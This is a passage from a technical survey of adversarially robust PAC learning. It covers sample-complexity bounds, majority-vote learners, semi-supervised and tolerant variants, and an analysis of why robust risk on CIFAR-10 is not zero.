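The bound holds only if we choose the classifier before looking at the test inputs. If we pick the best of 100 classifiers on the same test set, we must replace ln(1/δ) with ln(100/δ), and the bound rises to about 0.0008. The bound also needs a proof for every input. If the verifier returns "unknown" on 5 of the 10,000 inputs, counting them as errors gives a bound of about 0.0011. If we know only that some attacks failed, the calculation bounds the probability that those attacks succeed, and the robust risk may be much higher.

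The training examples cannot also serve as a test set, because the learner chose the classifier to fit them. In ordinary learning, this matters little once the sample is large compared with the VC dimension d, because every classifier in the class with zero training error is then likely to have low risk. But even with a sample that large, a classifier in the class with zero robust training error can have high robust risk.

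### A class of VC dimension 1 that defeats every proper learner

A proper learner must output a member of the hypothesis class. In 2019 Montasser and colleagues constructed a class with d = 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly, even though the problem is robustly realizable.

Let the inputs be 0, 1 and 2, all with positive labels, and let r = 0.2. The class contains three classifiers, h₁, h₂ and h₃, which are negative only at 0.1, 1.1 and 2.1 respectively, so each has robust loss 1 on exactly one input. The distribution gives probability 1/2 to each of two inputs, so the classifier that fails on the third has zero robust risk.

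Suppose the learner sees one example, the input 0. It can rule out h₁ but cannot tell whether the other input is 1 or 2. If it outputs h₂, the robust risk is 1/2 when the other input is 1 and zero when it is 2. If a coin toss decides the other input, either remaining hypothesis has an expected robust risk of 1/4.

The same construction works for any number m of examples:

1. Take 3m inputs with positive labels and perturbation sets that do not overlap.
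2. For every choice of m of these inputs, put one classifier in the class. It is negative at one point in the perturbation set of each chosen input and positive everywhere else. The negative points are never the inputs themselves, and no two classifiers share one.
3. Pick 2m of the inputs at random and let the distribution be uniform over them. The classifier that fails on the other m inputs has zero robust risk.
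4. Give the learner m examples. Whatever member of the class it outputs fails on m of the 3m inputs.

Every input the learner has seen is in the distribution. Each unseen input is in it with probability at least 1/2, because at least m of the distribution's 2m inputs are unseen and only m inputs lie outside it. So on average at least m/2 of the learner's m failures are on inputs in the distribution, and the expected robust risk is at least (m/2)/(2m) = 1/4. Montasser and colleagues conclude that for some choice of the distribution, the robust risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

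The VC dimension is 1 because every point is negative under at most one classifier. Labeling two points in every possible way would require one classifier that is negative at both and another that is negative only at the first, so the first point would be negative under two classifiers.

This class depends on m, so a learner might still succeed with more examples. To prevent that, Montasser and colleagues place the constructions for m = 1, 2, 3, ... at separate locations. They make each classifier negative on all the inputs of the other constructions, so a learner never gains by choosing a classifier from another construction. The combined class still has d = 1, and no number of examples is enough for a proper learner such as RERM.

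Digital images limit the size of the construction, because the roughly 2^(2.75m) classifiers that fail on an input each need a different point in its perturbation set. A CIFAR-10 ball of radius 8/255 contains about 10^3780 images, which allows m up to about 4,500. RERM does work beyond some sample size. According to Montasser, Idan Attias and two colleagues proved that if no perturbation set has more than k points, RERM needs on the order of d log k/ε examples, up to further logarithmic factors. For these balls log k is about 8,700, so the bound on the number of examples is thousands of times larger than in ordinary learning.

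An improper learner can avoid the problem by outputting the majority vote of h₁, h₂ and h₃. No two of them are negative at the same point, so the vote is positive everywhere, and it has zero robust risk on all three inputs.

### The 2019 learner and its sample bound

Montasser and colleagues also proved that an improper learner succeeds for every class with finite d and every choice of perturbation sets. Their bound on the number of examples uses the dual VC dimension d*, the largest number of classifiers in the class such that, for every way of assigning labels to them, some input receives those labels. For threshold classifiers d* = 1, because no input is negative under a lower threshold, such as 0.5, and positive under a higher one, such as 0.9. For linear classifiers d* is of the same order as d. In general it can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, which is 2,047 for d = 10.

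The learner builds a vote in four steps:

1. Run RERM on every group of training examples of a fixed size, of order d, and keep the resulting classifiers.
2. Replace each training example with all the points of its perturbation set, labelled as the example is. If the classifiers from step 1 cannot tell two points with the same label apart, keep only one of them. A finite list remains.
3. Run a boosting algorithm on this list. In each round it puts more weight on the points that earlier voters got wrong, and adds a classifier from step 1 whose weighted error is below 1/3. It stops when at least 5/9 of the voters are correct at every point.
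4. Keep a selection of the voters, of order d*, whose majority is still correct at every point.

Step 3 can always find a classifier. By ordinary learning theory, for any weighting of the list, there is a small group of points such that any classifier in the class has weighted error below 1/3 if it fits those points. RERM returns a classifier that fits them when it is run on the training examples they came from.

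The final vote has zero robust training loss, and we can rebuild it from only k of the training examples, where k is of order d·d*. The other m − k examples then act as a test set. There are at most m^k ways to choose the k examples, so the argument for a test set gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ [ k ln m + ln(1/δ) ] / (m − k).

For k = 100, m = 60,000 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 1.8%. The bound implies that on the order of d·d*/ε examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. This number can be exponential in d. Ignoring constants and logarithms, d = 10 and d* = 2,047 give about two million examples for a robust risk of 1%, compared with 1,000 for an ordinary risk of 1%. Montasser and colleagues left open whether any learner could avoid this increase.

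### Majority votes match ordinary learning

Two papers settled the question in 2026, independently and with different proofs. Montasser in August, and Hanneke and Shaeiri in September, showed that on the order of

( d + log(1/δ) ) / ε

examples are enough for every class and every choice of perturbation sets. Ordinary learning is the special case in which the adversary cannot move anything, and it already requires this many examples in the worst case, so only the constant can improve.

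Both learners run RERM on many random parts of the sample and take a majority vote. Montasser draws the parts with replacement, as in bagging, while Hanneke and Shaeiri keep each example with probability 1/2. The vote helps because the adversary must choose a single point. To fool one classifier, it can search the ball for any point where that classifier is wrong, but to fool the vote it needs a point where at least half of the classifiers are wrong at once. In the 2019 construction, the classifiers are all wrong at different points.

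| Learner | Examples for robust risk ε | RERM calls |
|---|---|---|
| Montasser and colleagues | d·d*/ε, up to logarithms | about m^d |
| Montasser | (d + log(1/δ))/ε | d* + log(1/δ) |
| Hanneke and Shaeiri, all subsets | (d + log(1/δ))/ε | exponential in m |

Hanneke and Shaeiri prove their result by counting. They take a sample of m examples on which some member of the class has zero robust loss. For each of the 2^m subsets A of the sample, let h_A be the classifier that RERM returns on A. For each example i, they test the majority vote of the 2^(m−1) classifiers whose subsets omit i on that example. Let q be the number of examples on which the corresponding vote makes a robust error. They claim that q ≤ 60d, however large the sample is.

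1. For each of these q examples, fix one point zᵢ in the perturbation set where the vote is wrong. At least half of the classifiers trained without example i are wrong at zᵢ, and they make up at least a quarter of all 2^m classifiers. On average, therefore, a classifier h_A is wrong at q/4 or more of the q points.
2. No classifier is wrong at more than q points. If a share g of the classifiers are wrong at q/5 points or more, then q/4 ≤ g·q + (1 − g)·q/5, and so g ≥ 1/16.
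3. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class of VC dimension d can label q points in at most (eq/d)^d different ways when q ≥ d, where e ≈ 2.718. So some single pattern, with at least q/5 errors, comes from at least 1/(16(eq/d)^d) of all subsets.
4. If A contains example i, then h_A is correct on the whole perturbation set of that example, including zᵢ. Every subset that produces this pattern must therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples. At most a share 2^(−q/5) of all subsets do so.

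Combining steps 3 and 4 gives

2^(q/5) ≤ 16 · (eq/d)^d.

At q = 60d, the left side is 4096^d and the right side is about 16 · 163^d, which is smaller for every d of at least 1. The left side also grows faster in q, so it stays larger for all q above 60d. Therefore q cannot exceed 60d.

This proof does not depend on the size of the perturbation sets, because it uses only one point per example, and that point is the same for every subset. With a single RERM classifier, the bad point would depend on the subset, so step 3 would no longer limit the number of patterns.

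Suppose we draw m + 1 examples and set one aside at random. The example set aside is a new, independent input for the vote built from the other m. The vote's expected robust risk therefore equals the expected share of errors in the test above, which is at most 60d/(m + 1). With d = 10 and 60,000 training examples, this is at most 1%. The constant 60 was chosen for convenience and works for all d. For d = 10, solving the inequality directly gives q ≤ 348 instead of 600, which lowers the bound on the expected risk to about 0.6%.

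A learner with low expected risk can still have high risk on some training samples. Both papers therefore combine predictors trained on the first t examples, for many values of t. Hanneke and Shaeiri take a majority vote of these predictors. If the majority errs somewhere in a ball, at least half of the predictors err at the same point, so its robust risk is at most twice their average robust risk. This average is rarely much larger than its expected value, and guaranteeing confidence 1 − δ adds only a term of order log(1/δ)/m to the bound.

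These sample sizes are impractical for image classifiers. For linear classifiers on CIFAR-10 images, d = 3,073, so 60d is 184,380, more than three times the number of training images, and d is even larger for neural networks. The theorem also assumes that RERM returns a classifier with exactly zero robust loss on each part of the sample, which adversarial training does not guarantee.

### When the vote can stay inside the class

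For some classes the majority vote is itself a member, or close to one. The majority of the thresholds 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 is the threshold 0.6. Hanneke and Shaeiri describe such classes by their projection number, the smallest k of at least 2 with the following property: for any finite collection of members, some member of the class agrees with the majority at every point where fewer than a share 1/k of the collection disagrees with it. Threshold classifiers have k = 2. When k is finite, a proper learner needs on the order of

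( k·d·log k + log(1/δ) ) / ε

examples for robust risk ε. The class in the 2019 counterexample has d = 1 and no proper learner, so its projection number must be infinite.

### Without realizability

If every member of the class has positive robust risk, let R* be the lowest value, or the infimum if no member attains it. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, an improper learner reaches

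R(h) ≤ R* + C · ( √(R*·D/m) + D/m ), where D = d + log(1/δ)

and C is a universal constant. The number of examples needed to come within ε of R* is of order D/ε², again the same as in ordinary learning. Montasser's bound for this case has an extra factor of log² m.

The formula shows how much realizability reduces the excess risk. If D/m = 0.001 and we ignore the constant C, the excess risk is 0.001 when R* = 0 and 0.011, eleven times as much, when R* = 0.1. A small positive R* adds little, since the excess risk is only 0.002 when R* = 0.001.

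The learner also has to change, because a plain majority discards how close each vote was. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead use the share of positive votes as a score and use held-out examples to choose the cutoff above which the learner predicts "positive".

### Why the number of RERM calls depends on d*

The full vote over 2^m subsets is too large to compute, but a random sample of its voters is a good substitute. Montasser's method needs on the order of d* + log(1/δ) calls to RERM, which can run in parallel. He also proves that fewer than d* calls are not always enough. For every d and every m, there is a family of classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 such that any learner making at most d* − 1 calls fails on one of them, with robust risk above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, although the problem is robustly realizable. For d = 10 that means at least 2,047 calls, whereas three calls to empirical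 risk minimization are enough in ordinary learning.

In the proof, the learner can access the class only through RERM. Let B = 2^d − 1, so that d* = 2B + 1. Each point that the adversary can use has a correct label, and at most B classifiers get it wrong. A majority vote of any 2B + 1 different classifiers is therefore correct at all of these points.

With only 2B classifiers, the learner may be unable to determine the correct label. For example, at each of two points, B classifiers (group P) might output "negative" while the other B (group Q) output "positive". If the first point's correct label is positive and the second's is negative, exactly the classifiers in P are wrong at the first point and exactly those in Q are wrong at the second. The learner cannot distinguish the points from the classifiers' outputs, which are the same at both. The construction contains many copies of this arrangement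 with the points shuffled at random, so the learner can do little better than guess on a copy missing from the training data.

For linear classifiers, d* is of order d and the number of calls is modest by comparison, but each call is a complete robust training run.

### Finite VC dimension is sufficient but not necessary

A stronger adversary can make learning easier by making most of the class irrelevant. Suppose the class contains every function on an infinite set of inputs, so that d is infinite, and the adversary can change any input into any other. Only the two constant classifiers can have zero robust risk, and one example shows which of them to output. *Adversarially Robust Learning* gives a less extreme example, with linear classifiers on infinitely many features. If the adversary can change all but ten features at will, the learner can use only those ten and needs only on the order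 of ten examples for a fixed target risk.

That paper defines another dimension, based on a graph of all robustly realizable datasets. This dimension is finite exactly when a class is robustly learnable for given perturbation sets, and it determines the number of examples needed up to logarithmic factors. Montasser's 2026 result implies that the dimension is at most a constant times d.

When d is infinite, whether a learner can reach low robust risk can depend on the information it has about the adversary. Suppose each location has one positive input, one negative input and a third point between them. The adversary can move exactly one of the two inputs to the third point, and the class allows either label there. A learner given the perturbation sets labels the third point to match the input that can reach it, and needs no examples. A learner that sees perturbation sets only for its training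 examples has to guess the third point's label at every other location. *Adversarially Robust Learning* proves that such a learner's expected robust risk can be at least 1/6 at any sample size. This applies to adversarial training, which perturbs only the training examples.

### Few labels, many unlabelled inputs

Labels are usually harder to obtain than inputs. In *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability*, Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022) ask how many of the examples need labels. The answer depends on a dimension d_U, the largest number of inputs whose perturbation sets the class can label in every possible way, with a single label throughout each set. This dimension never exceeds d and can be zero when d is infinite.

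An extreme case shows why labels may be unnecessary. Let r = 0.2, and for each whole number i from 1 to 1,000 take a positive input at 10i and a negative input at 10i + 0.4. Their closed balls share the single point 10i + 0.2. The class contains all classifiers that are positive on the rest of each left-hand ball and negative on the rest of each right-hand ball, with either label at each shared point. A robustly realizable distribution gives positive probability to at most one input of each pair. The location of an input already tells us its label, so d_U = 0. What the learner must find out is which input of each pair occurs, because that input decides the label of the shared point, and unlabelled inputs are enough to show it. (The version that Attias and colleagues print makes both balls positive, which would leave nothing to learn.)

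Their general algorithm has four steps:

1. For each classifier in the class, count every input whose perturbation set receives both labels as an error, whatever its true label.
2. Use the labelled examples to learn a classifier h₁ with ordinary risk at most ε/3 under this stricter count.
3. Label a large unlabelled sample with h₁.
4. Run a robust learner that does not need realizability on this sample, and output its result h₂.

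The classifier h₁ may have high robust risk, since it is used only to supply labels. Its labels are wrong on at most a fraction ε/3 of inputs, so some classifier in the class has robust risk of at most about ε/3 measured against them. Step 4 adds at most ε/3, and going back to the true labels adds another ε/3, for a total of ε. The method needs on the order of d_U/ε labels, up to logarithmic factors. It needs as many unlabelled inputs as a fully supervised robust learner would need labelled examples, so it uses fewer labels without using more data. With the 2026 learner in step 4, the number of unlabelled inputs is of order d/ε.

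This saving depends on realizability. If the lowest robust risk in the class is η > 0, the same algorithm guarantees only a robust risk of at most 3η + ε, so when η is 2%, the result could be about 6%. Attias and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee less than about 1.5η with a number of labels of order d_U. A guarantee of η + ε can require as many labels as learning without unlabelled inputs.

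Linear classifiers give a natural example. Let the inputs have Euclidean length at most 1, let the boundary pass through the origin, and let γ be the radius of the perturbation sets. Suppose the class can label the balls around k inputs x₁, …, xₖ in every way. For each choice of signs yᵢ there is then a unit vector w with yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ γ for every i, and adding these inequalities gives

‖y₁x₁ + … + yₖxₖ‖ ≥ kγ.

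If we choose the signs by coin tosses, however, the squared length on the left averages to the sum of the ‖xᵢ‖², which is at most k. So k²γ² ≤ k, and k ≤ 1/γ². For γ = 0.05, d_U is at most 400 regardless of the inputs' dimension, while d for CIFAR-10 images is about 3,000. Attias and colleagues guarantee low ordinary risk from about d_U/ε labelled examples alone, but the learner also needs the unlabelled inputs to reach low robust risk.

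### Linear classifiers with and without spare margin

Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that low robust risk can require more examples than low ordinary risk. They consider data that a linear classifier can separate robustly at radius r but at no larger radius. For every learner and every number m of training examples, they find such a distribution on which the expected robust risk is at least a constant times n/m, where n is the input dimension. On the same distribution, a support vector machine has an expected ordinary risk of order 1/m, with no factor of n.

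Even in one dimension, low robust risk can take more examples than low ordinary risk. In the earlier example with classes uniform on [0, 0.4] and [0.8, 1.2] and r = 0.2, every threshold between 0.4 and 0.8 has zero ordinary risk, but only 0.6 has zero robust risk. A learner that places the threshold halfway between the closest negative and positive examples in a sample of 100 misses 0.6 by about 0.004 on average. Its ordinary risk is almost certainly zero, and its expected robust risk is about 0.5%. To lower its robust risk further, it needs more inputs near the edges of the classes. In n dimensions the learner must get both the direction and the position of the boundary right, and the number of inputs it needs near the edges grows with n.

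The factor n disappears when a margin separates the perturbed classes. Suppose the boundary of a linear classifier through the origin is at Euclidean distance at least γ from every perturbed input, and no perturbed input is longer than L. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use an adversarial version of the perceptron, an algorithm that corrects a weight vector w after each mistake. The algorithm starts with w = 0. For each example (x, y), it finds the point z in U(x) with the lowest value of y(w·z), and if this value is zero or negative, it adds y·z to w.

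The algorithm makes at most (L/γ)² corrections. Let u be the unit weight vector of the robust classifier. Each correction raises w·u by at least γ, so ‖w‖ ≥ kγ after k corrections. Since y(w·z) is not positive when a correction is made, each correction also raises ‖w‖² by at most L², so ‖w‖² ≤ kL². Therefore k²γ² ≤ kL², which gives k ≤ (L/γ)².

Each example is new to the algorithm when it arrives, and the algorithm corrects its classifier whenever that classifier has robust loss 1 on the example. If we stop at a random one of the m examples and output the current classifier, its expected robust risk is therefore at most (L/γ)²/m. With L = 1, γ = 0.05 and 50,000 examples, this bound is 0.8% in any dimension. Bhattacharjee and colleagues output the last classifier instead and state a bound of the same order.

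All of this is consistent with the 2026 theorems, which compare worst cases over all distributions. The hardest distributions for ordinary learning are as hard as the hardest distributions for robust learning. But on a distribution that is easy for ordinary learning, robust learning can still require n times as many examples.

### Robust overfitting in trained networks

Adversarially trained networks often have much lower robust error on the training images than on new ones. Ludwig Schmidt and others reported in 2018 that this gap can be large even when the ordinary training and test errors are close. Continued training can widen the gap. Leslie Rice and colleagues described this in 2020 as robust overfitting, in which the robust training loss keeps falling while the robust risk on new inputs rises.

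The counterexample with d = 1 proves that such a gap can arise even when optimization is perfect and the problem is robustly realizable. Whether it explains the behaviour of networks is unknown. Montasser and colleagues left open whether any practically interesting class of networks has a gap between proper and improper learning, and the 2026 papers do not answer this. Other explanations also fit the observations. The attack used in training may miss errors, so the true robust training loss may not be low. Some labels may be wrong or ambiguous, and a network that fits such a label throughout a ball is then wrong across that region. Finally, 50,000 images may be too few for such rich classes, even without an adversary.

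A practical response is to save the network at regular intervals during training and keep the version with the lowest robust error on held-out images. Selecting among many versions makes the error estimate somewhat less precise. With 200 saved versions and 10,000 held-out images, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that all 200 measured robust errors are within about 2.1 percentage points of their true values, provided a verifier can determine for every image whether an allowed perturbation causes an error.

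The 2026 proofs suggest another response, which is to train several networks on random halves of the data and combine their predictions by vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri pose the open question of whether this would reduce robust overfitting. The theorem does not predict the outcome, because each network would be trained on only half the images, and networks with the same architecture may be wrong at the same points, in which case voting would help little.

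A vote is also harder to verify than a single network. If more than half of the networks have a certificate for an input, the vote is robustly correct there. But the vote can be robust even when none of the networks is. Suppose three networks are each wrong at one point in the ball around the input 0, at 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 respectively. None of them has a certificate, but at least two are correct at every point, so the vote is correct throughout the ball. Proving this requires analysing all three networks together.

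## Finding out why the risk is not zero, and relaxing the goal

Even the best image classifiers are far from zero robust risk. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed the 186 adversarially trained networks on it, the newest of which dates from 2024. For certified accuracy, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, compare networks whose training made them easier to verify. The best results on test images are:

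| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Evidence | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | attacks | 93.6% | at most 75.3% | at least 24.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | certificates | 54.8% | at least 40.4% | at most 59.6% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | attacks | 78.8% | at most 62.1% | at least 37.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | certificates | 40.1% | at least 28.2% | at most 71.8% |

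Each row describes a different network. The ImageNet network misclassifies 21.2% of the unaltered images, and this ordinary error makes up more than half of the robust risk found by attacks. On CIFAR-10, ordinary error accounts for only 6.4 of the 24.7 percentage points.

The certified figures are low partly because networks that are easy to verify tend to be less accurate. The CIFAR-10 network that Melis and colleagues trained for a radius of 8/255 withstands AutoAttack on 36.7% of test images, and the verifier certifies 35.8%, so its robust risk on those images is known to within one percentage point. An adversarially trained network with the same architecture withstands the attacks on 42.0%, but the verifier certified none of the first ten images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each.

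For ImageNet, *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 32.7% at radius 1.5, using random smoothing. Smoothing certificates usually are for Euclidean balls, so this figure is not comparable with those for ℓ∞ balls of radius 4/255. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the corners of such an ℓ∞ ball are at a Euclidean distance of about 6.1 from its centre.

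RobustBench records accuracy only on test images. Without the robust accuracy on training images, we can't tell whether a network failed to fit them or fitted them but failed on new images.

### Splitting the risk by cause

Let R₀ be the lowest robust risk of any function, R_H the infimum over the hypothesis class, and R̂_min the lowest empirical robust risk in the class. The robust risk of a trained classifier h is then

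R(h) = R₀ + (R_H − R₀) + (R̂_min − R_H) + (R̂(h) − R̂_min) + (R(h) − R̂(h)).

The term R₀ comes from overlapping classes and noisy labels, and R_H − R₀ comes from a hypothesis class that is too small. The third term is zero or negative on average, because the lowest robust risk achievable on a sample is, on average, no higher than the lowest true robust risk in the hypothesis class. The fourth term comes from poor optimization, and the last is the gap between robust risk on the training data and on new inputs. In a robustly realizable problem, the first three terms are zero with probability one, leaving only the last two.

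The radius has no separate term because it is part of the definition of robust loss. If the radius is too large, the loss penalizes classifiers for answers that people would consider correct.

| Cause | Sign | CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping classes or wrong labels | Differently labelled examples conflict | No conflicts in the dataset, but the population may have some |
| Radius too large | People's labels change inside the ball | Affects about 7% of test images |
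| Class too small | Robust training loss stays up even with exact optimization | Unlikely on the dataset, unknown for the population |
| Poor optimization | Robust training loss stays up although a better fit exists | Occurs in some training methods, unknown for the best network |
| Too few examples | Robust training loss is zero but test loss is high | Probably contributes, by an unknown amount |

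Several causes can be present at once, and two of them are hard to tell apart. When a network's robust training loss stays high, the class may be too limited or the optimizer may have missed a better fit. For linear classifiers, the convex program described earlier determines which is the case. For networks, we can only search for a better fit, and finding one shows that the optimizer missed it.

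*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a clear case of poor optimization in fast adversarial training, which saves time by using an attack that needs less computation. On CIFAR-10, one such method collapsed in half its runs. With a guard added, none of four runs collapsed, and the networks averaged 50.5% under AutoAttack. The class of networks and the training data were the same in both cases, so neither caused the collapse. The collapse does not show up in the training loss, so a low loss computed with a weak attack is not a sign of a good fit.

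*Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) gives a linear example in which the only problem is too little training data. The first coordinate of an input is 6 if its label is positive and −6 if it is negative, and the other 999 coordinates are Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The adversary can change only the first coordinate, by up to 4.5, so the classifier that reads the sign of this coordinate has zero robust risk. But with 50 training examples, a linear classifier can fit the labels from the noise alone. The standard maximum-margin classifier and its adversarially trained version both have zero robust training loss, but the robust risk is about 2% for the standard classifier and about 31% for the adversarially trained one.

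Adversarial training does worse in this example because it fits the classifier to inputs whose first coordinate is only 1.5 or −1.5. That makes the one useful coordinate look weaker, so the classifier relies more on noise. Clarysse and colleagues found that adversarial training also did worse on small subsets of CIFAR-10 when the attack covered part of the image with a black square. Their result concerns attacks that remove information about the object, so it does not show that adversarial training is harmful at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

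### Which causes apply to CIFAR-10

Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022) compared all 60,000 CIFAR-10 training and test images with one another in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*. They found the same class separation, 54/255, as within the training set. The dataset therefore has no conflicts at 8/255, although the population may have some.

The conflict test can also miss wrong labels, but these account for very little of the 24.7% risk, because an ordinary classifier listed by Bunzel agrees with 99.5% of the test labels.

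*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) gives direct evidence that the radius is too large for some images. The researchers trained a network with 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and collected the 2,629 altered test images that fooled it. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 labelled these images. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule 727 images were invalid, or 28% of the network's errors and 7.3% of the test set. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

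Earlier work needed changes of about 25/255 to fool people reliably. Attacks on a robust network seem to find more meaningful changes, and they succeed at a third of that size. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-100 that "not infrequently" changed what people saw, but it gives no count.

As with the altered MNIST digits, a function with zero robust risk would disagree with people on these images. They make up about 7% of the test set, so a classifier that always agreed with people would have a robust risk of about 7%. This estimate is rough because the team labelled its own images and examined only those that fooled its network.

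Errors on the test images are unlikely to come from a hypothesis class that is too small, since the network that Yang and colleagues trained on those same images was almost perfectly robust on them. But the known bounds on network size do not show whether a network of practical size has low robust risk on the population.

Having too few training examples probably contributes to the robust risk. Robey shows typical robust overfitting in a small network, whose robust test accuracy rises sharply when the learning rate first drops, at epoch 100, and then falls as training continues. More data helps. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.7% robust accuracy by training on 500 million images, most of them synthetic, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. But they also used a larger network and more computation than earlier work, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of data.

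To separate these effects, they trained networks of eight sizes on datasets of up to 100 million images and fitted the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. The constant E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data and an unlimited network. It corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%, close to the 90.5% that the researchers estimate for people on the same altered images.

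This agreement is weak evidence that ambiguous images account for most of the last 10%. According to the formula, reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as the largest runs used, so the prediction extrapolates far beyond those runs. E also describes only one family of networks and one training method, and other methods might level off at a different level. The human estimate assumes that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network got right.

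Of the 26.3 points of robust risk for the network in that study, about 7 come from the radius and 19 from other causes. The available evidence is not enough to divide the 19 points among optimization, too few examples and limits of the class. Measuring robust accuracy on the training images would be a useful first step.

### Letting the radius follow the data

If the radius is the problem, one solution is to choose it from the data. In *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, Sadia Chowdhury and Ruth Urner define the margin rate Φ(r) of a distribution as the probability of the margin region, at radius r, of a best ordinary classifier that labels points outside the data by the nearer class. They prove that if Φ(r) is at most ε, this classifier has a robust risk within ε of the lowest possible, and any best robust classifier has an ordinary risk within ε of the lowest possible.

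In the earlier example of two Gaussian classes with means −1 and 1 and standard deviation 0.25, Φ(0.2) is about 0.07%, so requiring robustness at r = 0.2 lowers ordinary accuracy by at most 0.07 percentage points. In other cases, a slight increase in the radius can lower accuracy much more. For example, if a negative input at 0 and a positive input at 1 are equally likely, the threshold 0.5 has zero ordinary risk and zero robust risk at r = 0.49. At r = 0.51 the lowest robust risk is 1/2, and a constant classifier, which mislabels half the inputs, attains it.

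Even a radius that causes no conflicts can be too small for some inputs. Chowdhury and Urner consider negative inputs at (−1, 0.9) and (1, 0.9) and positive inputs at (−1, 1.1) and (1, 2). The two inputs on the left are 0.2 apart, so a single radius cannot exceed 0.1. A horizontal boundary at height 1 has zero robust risk at that radius, but it passes within 0.1 of the input (1, 0.9), and a different boundary could give that input a margin of about 0.55.

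They therefore propose an adaptive loss, which is 1 if h mislabels x or changes its label somewhere in the largest ball around x on which the best ordinary classifier is constant. The adaptive risk of the best ordinary classifier then equals its ordinary risk, so accuracy and robustness no longer conflict.

The best ordinary classifier is unknown, so they also define a version for samples. Let ρᵢ be the distance from example i to the nearest example with a different label, and give example i an open ball of radius c·ρᵢ. If c is at most 1/2, balls with different labels never overlap. This is because when examples i and j have different labels, ρᵢ and ρⱼ are each at most the distance between them, so the two radii add up to at most that distance. In the four-point example, c = 1/2 gives the inputs on the left a radius of 0.1 and those on the right a radius of 0.55.

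The drawback is that nobody knows in advance how large a change the classifier will withstand. An input close to the other class gets a tiny ball, and if an image appears twice with one copy mislabelled, both copies get a ball of radius zero. Every sample also passes the conflict test automatically, so passing no longer indicates whether the goal makes sense.

For images, the sample version has the opposite problem: the radius can be too large. In CIFAR-10, c = 1/2 gives every image a radius of at least 27/255, but people label some images differently after a perturbation of only 8/255.

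Chowdhury and Urner prove that the nearest-neighbour rule reaches low ordinary risk when trained on random points from these balls, provided the input determines the label. The number of examples in the theorem grows exponentially with the input dimension, and the theorem does not bound the adaptive risk.

Robi Bhattacharjee and Kamalika Chaudhuri studied a similar goal in 2021 for non-parametric methods, which make predictions from stored examples rather than fitting a fixed set of parameters. Their target classifier agrees with the best ordinary classifier on every input that can occur, and gives any other point the label of the nearest such input. Each input then has a robust region whose size and shape depend on the data around it. They give conditions under which nearest-neighbour and kernel methods approach this target as the sample grows. The guarantee holds only in the limit, so a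 classifier trained on a finite sample may still be far from the target.

### Competing with a slightly larger ball

Tolerant learning keeps a fixed radius r for the adversary but compares the learner with classifiers that face a stronger one. For a tolerance γ > 0, the learner must output h with

R_r(h) ≤ inf R_(1+γ)r(g) + ε,

where the infimum is over members g of the hypothesis class and the subscripts give the radius. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance* (2022) introduced this goal and proved guarantees for a popular heuristic called "perturb-and-smooth", which trains on randomly altered inputs and then smooths the resulting classifier.

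The counterexample with VC dimension 1 shows why smoothing helps. Each of its classifiers is negative at one isolated point, which the adversary can exploit. Taking the majority label over a small interval around each point removes all these isolated errors. But to smooth at the edge of a ball, the learner needs the right labels slightly outside it, and the larger ball guarantees them.

Early bounds for perturb-and-smooth grew exponentially with the dimension of the space. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning With Tolerance*, gave a simpler learner that needs a number of examples linear in the VC dimension d. As Montasser states the bound, it is of order

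[ d·(log d + n·log(1 + 1/γ)) + log(1/δ) ] / ε,

up to logarithmic factors, where n is the input dimension. For n = 3,072 and γ = 0.1, the factor n·log(1 + 1/γ) is about 7,400.

The 2026 bounds for learning without tolerance have no such factor, so tolerance no longer has an advantage in the worst-case number of examples, but it can still give simpler classifiers. The 2026 learners output a vote over many classifiers, whereas the 2025 learner is "almost proper", meaning its output is similar to a member of the class.

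Tolerance weakens the guarantee when the larger balls around points with opposite labels meet. In the first four-point example, with negatives at 0 and 0.4 and positives at 1.0 and 1.3, the threshold 0.7 has zero robust risk at r = 0.2. With γ = 0.4, the comparison radius is 0.28 and no such balls meet, so the learner must still reach a risk of at most ε. With γ = 0.5, the comparison radius is 0.3 and the balls around 0.4 and 1.0 touch. The lowest risk at that radius is 1/4, so a tolerant learner may fail on a quarter of the inputs even though zero risk is possible at r = 0.2.

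### Ignoring a small part of each ball

Probabilistic robustness, which Alexander Robey and colleagues proposed in 2022, lets the classifier be wrong on a small fraction τ of each perturbation set. If z is a random point of U(x), for instance a uniform one, the loss is

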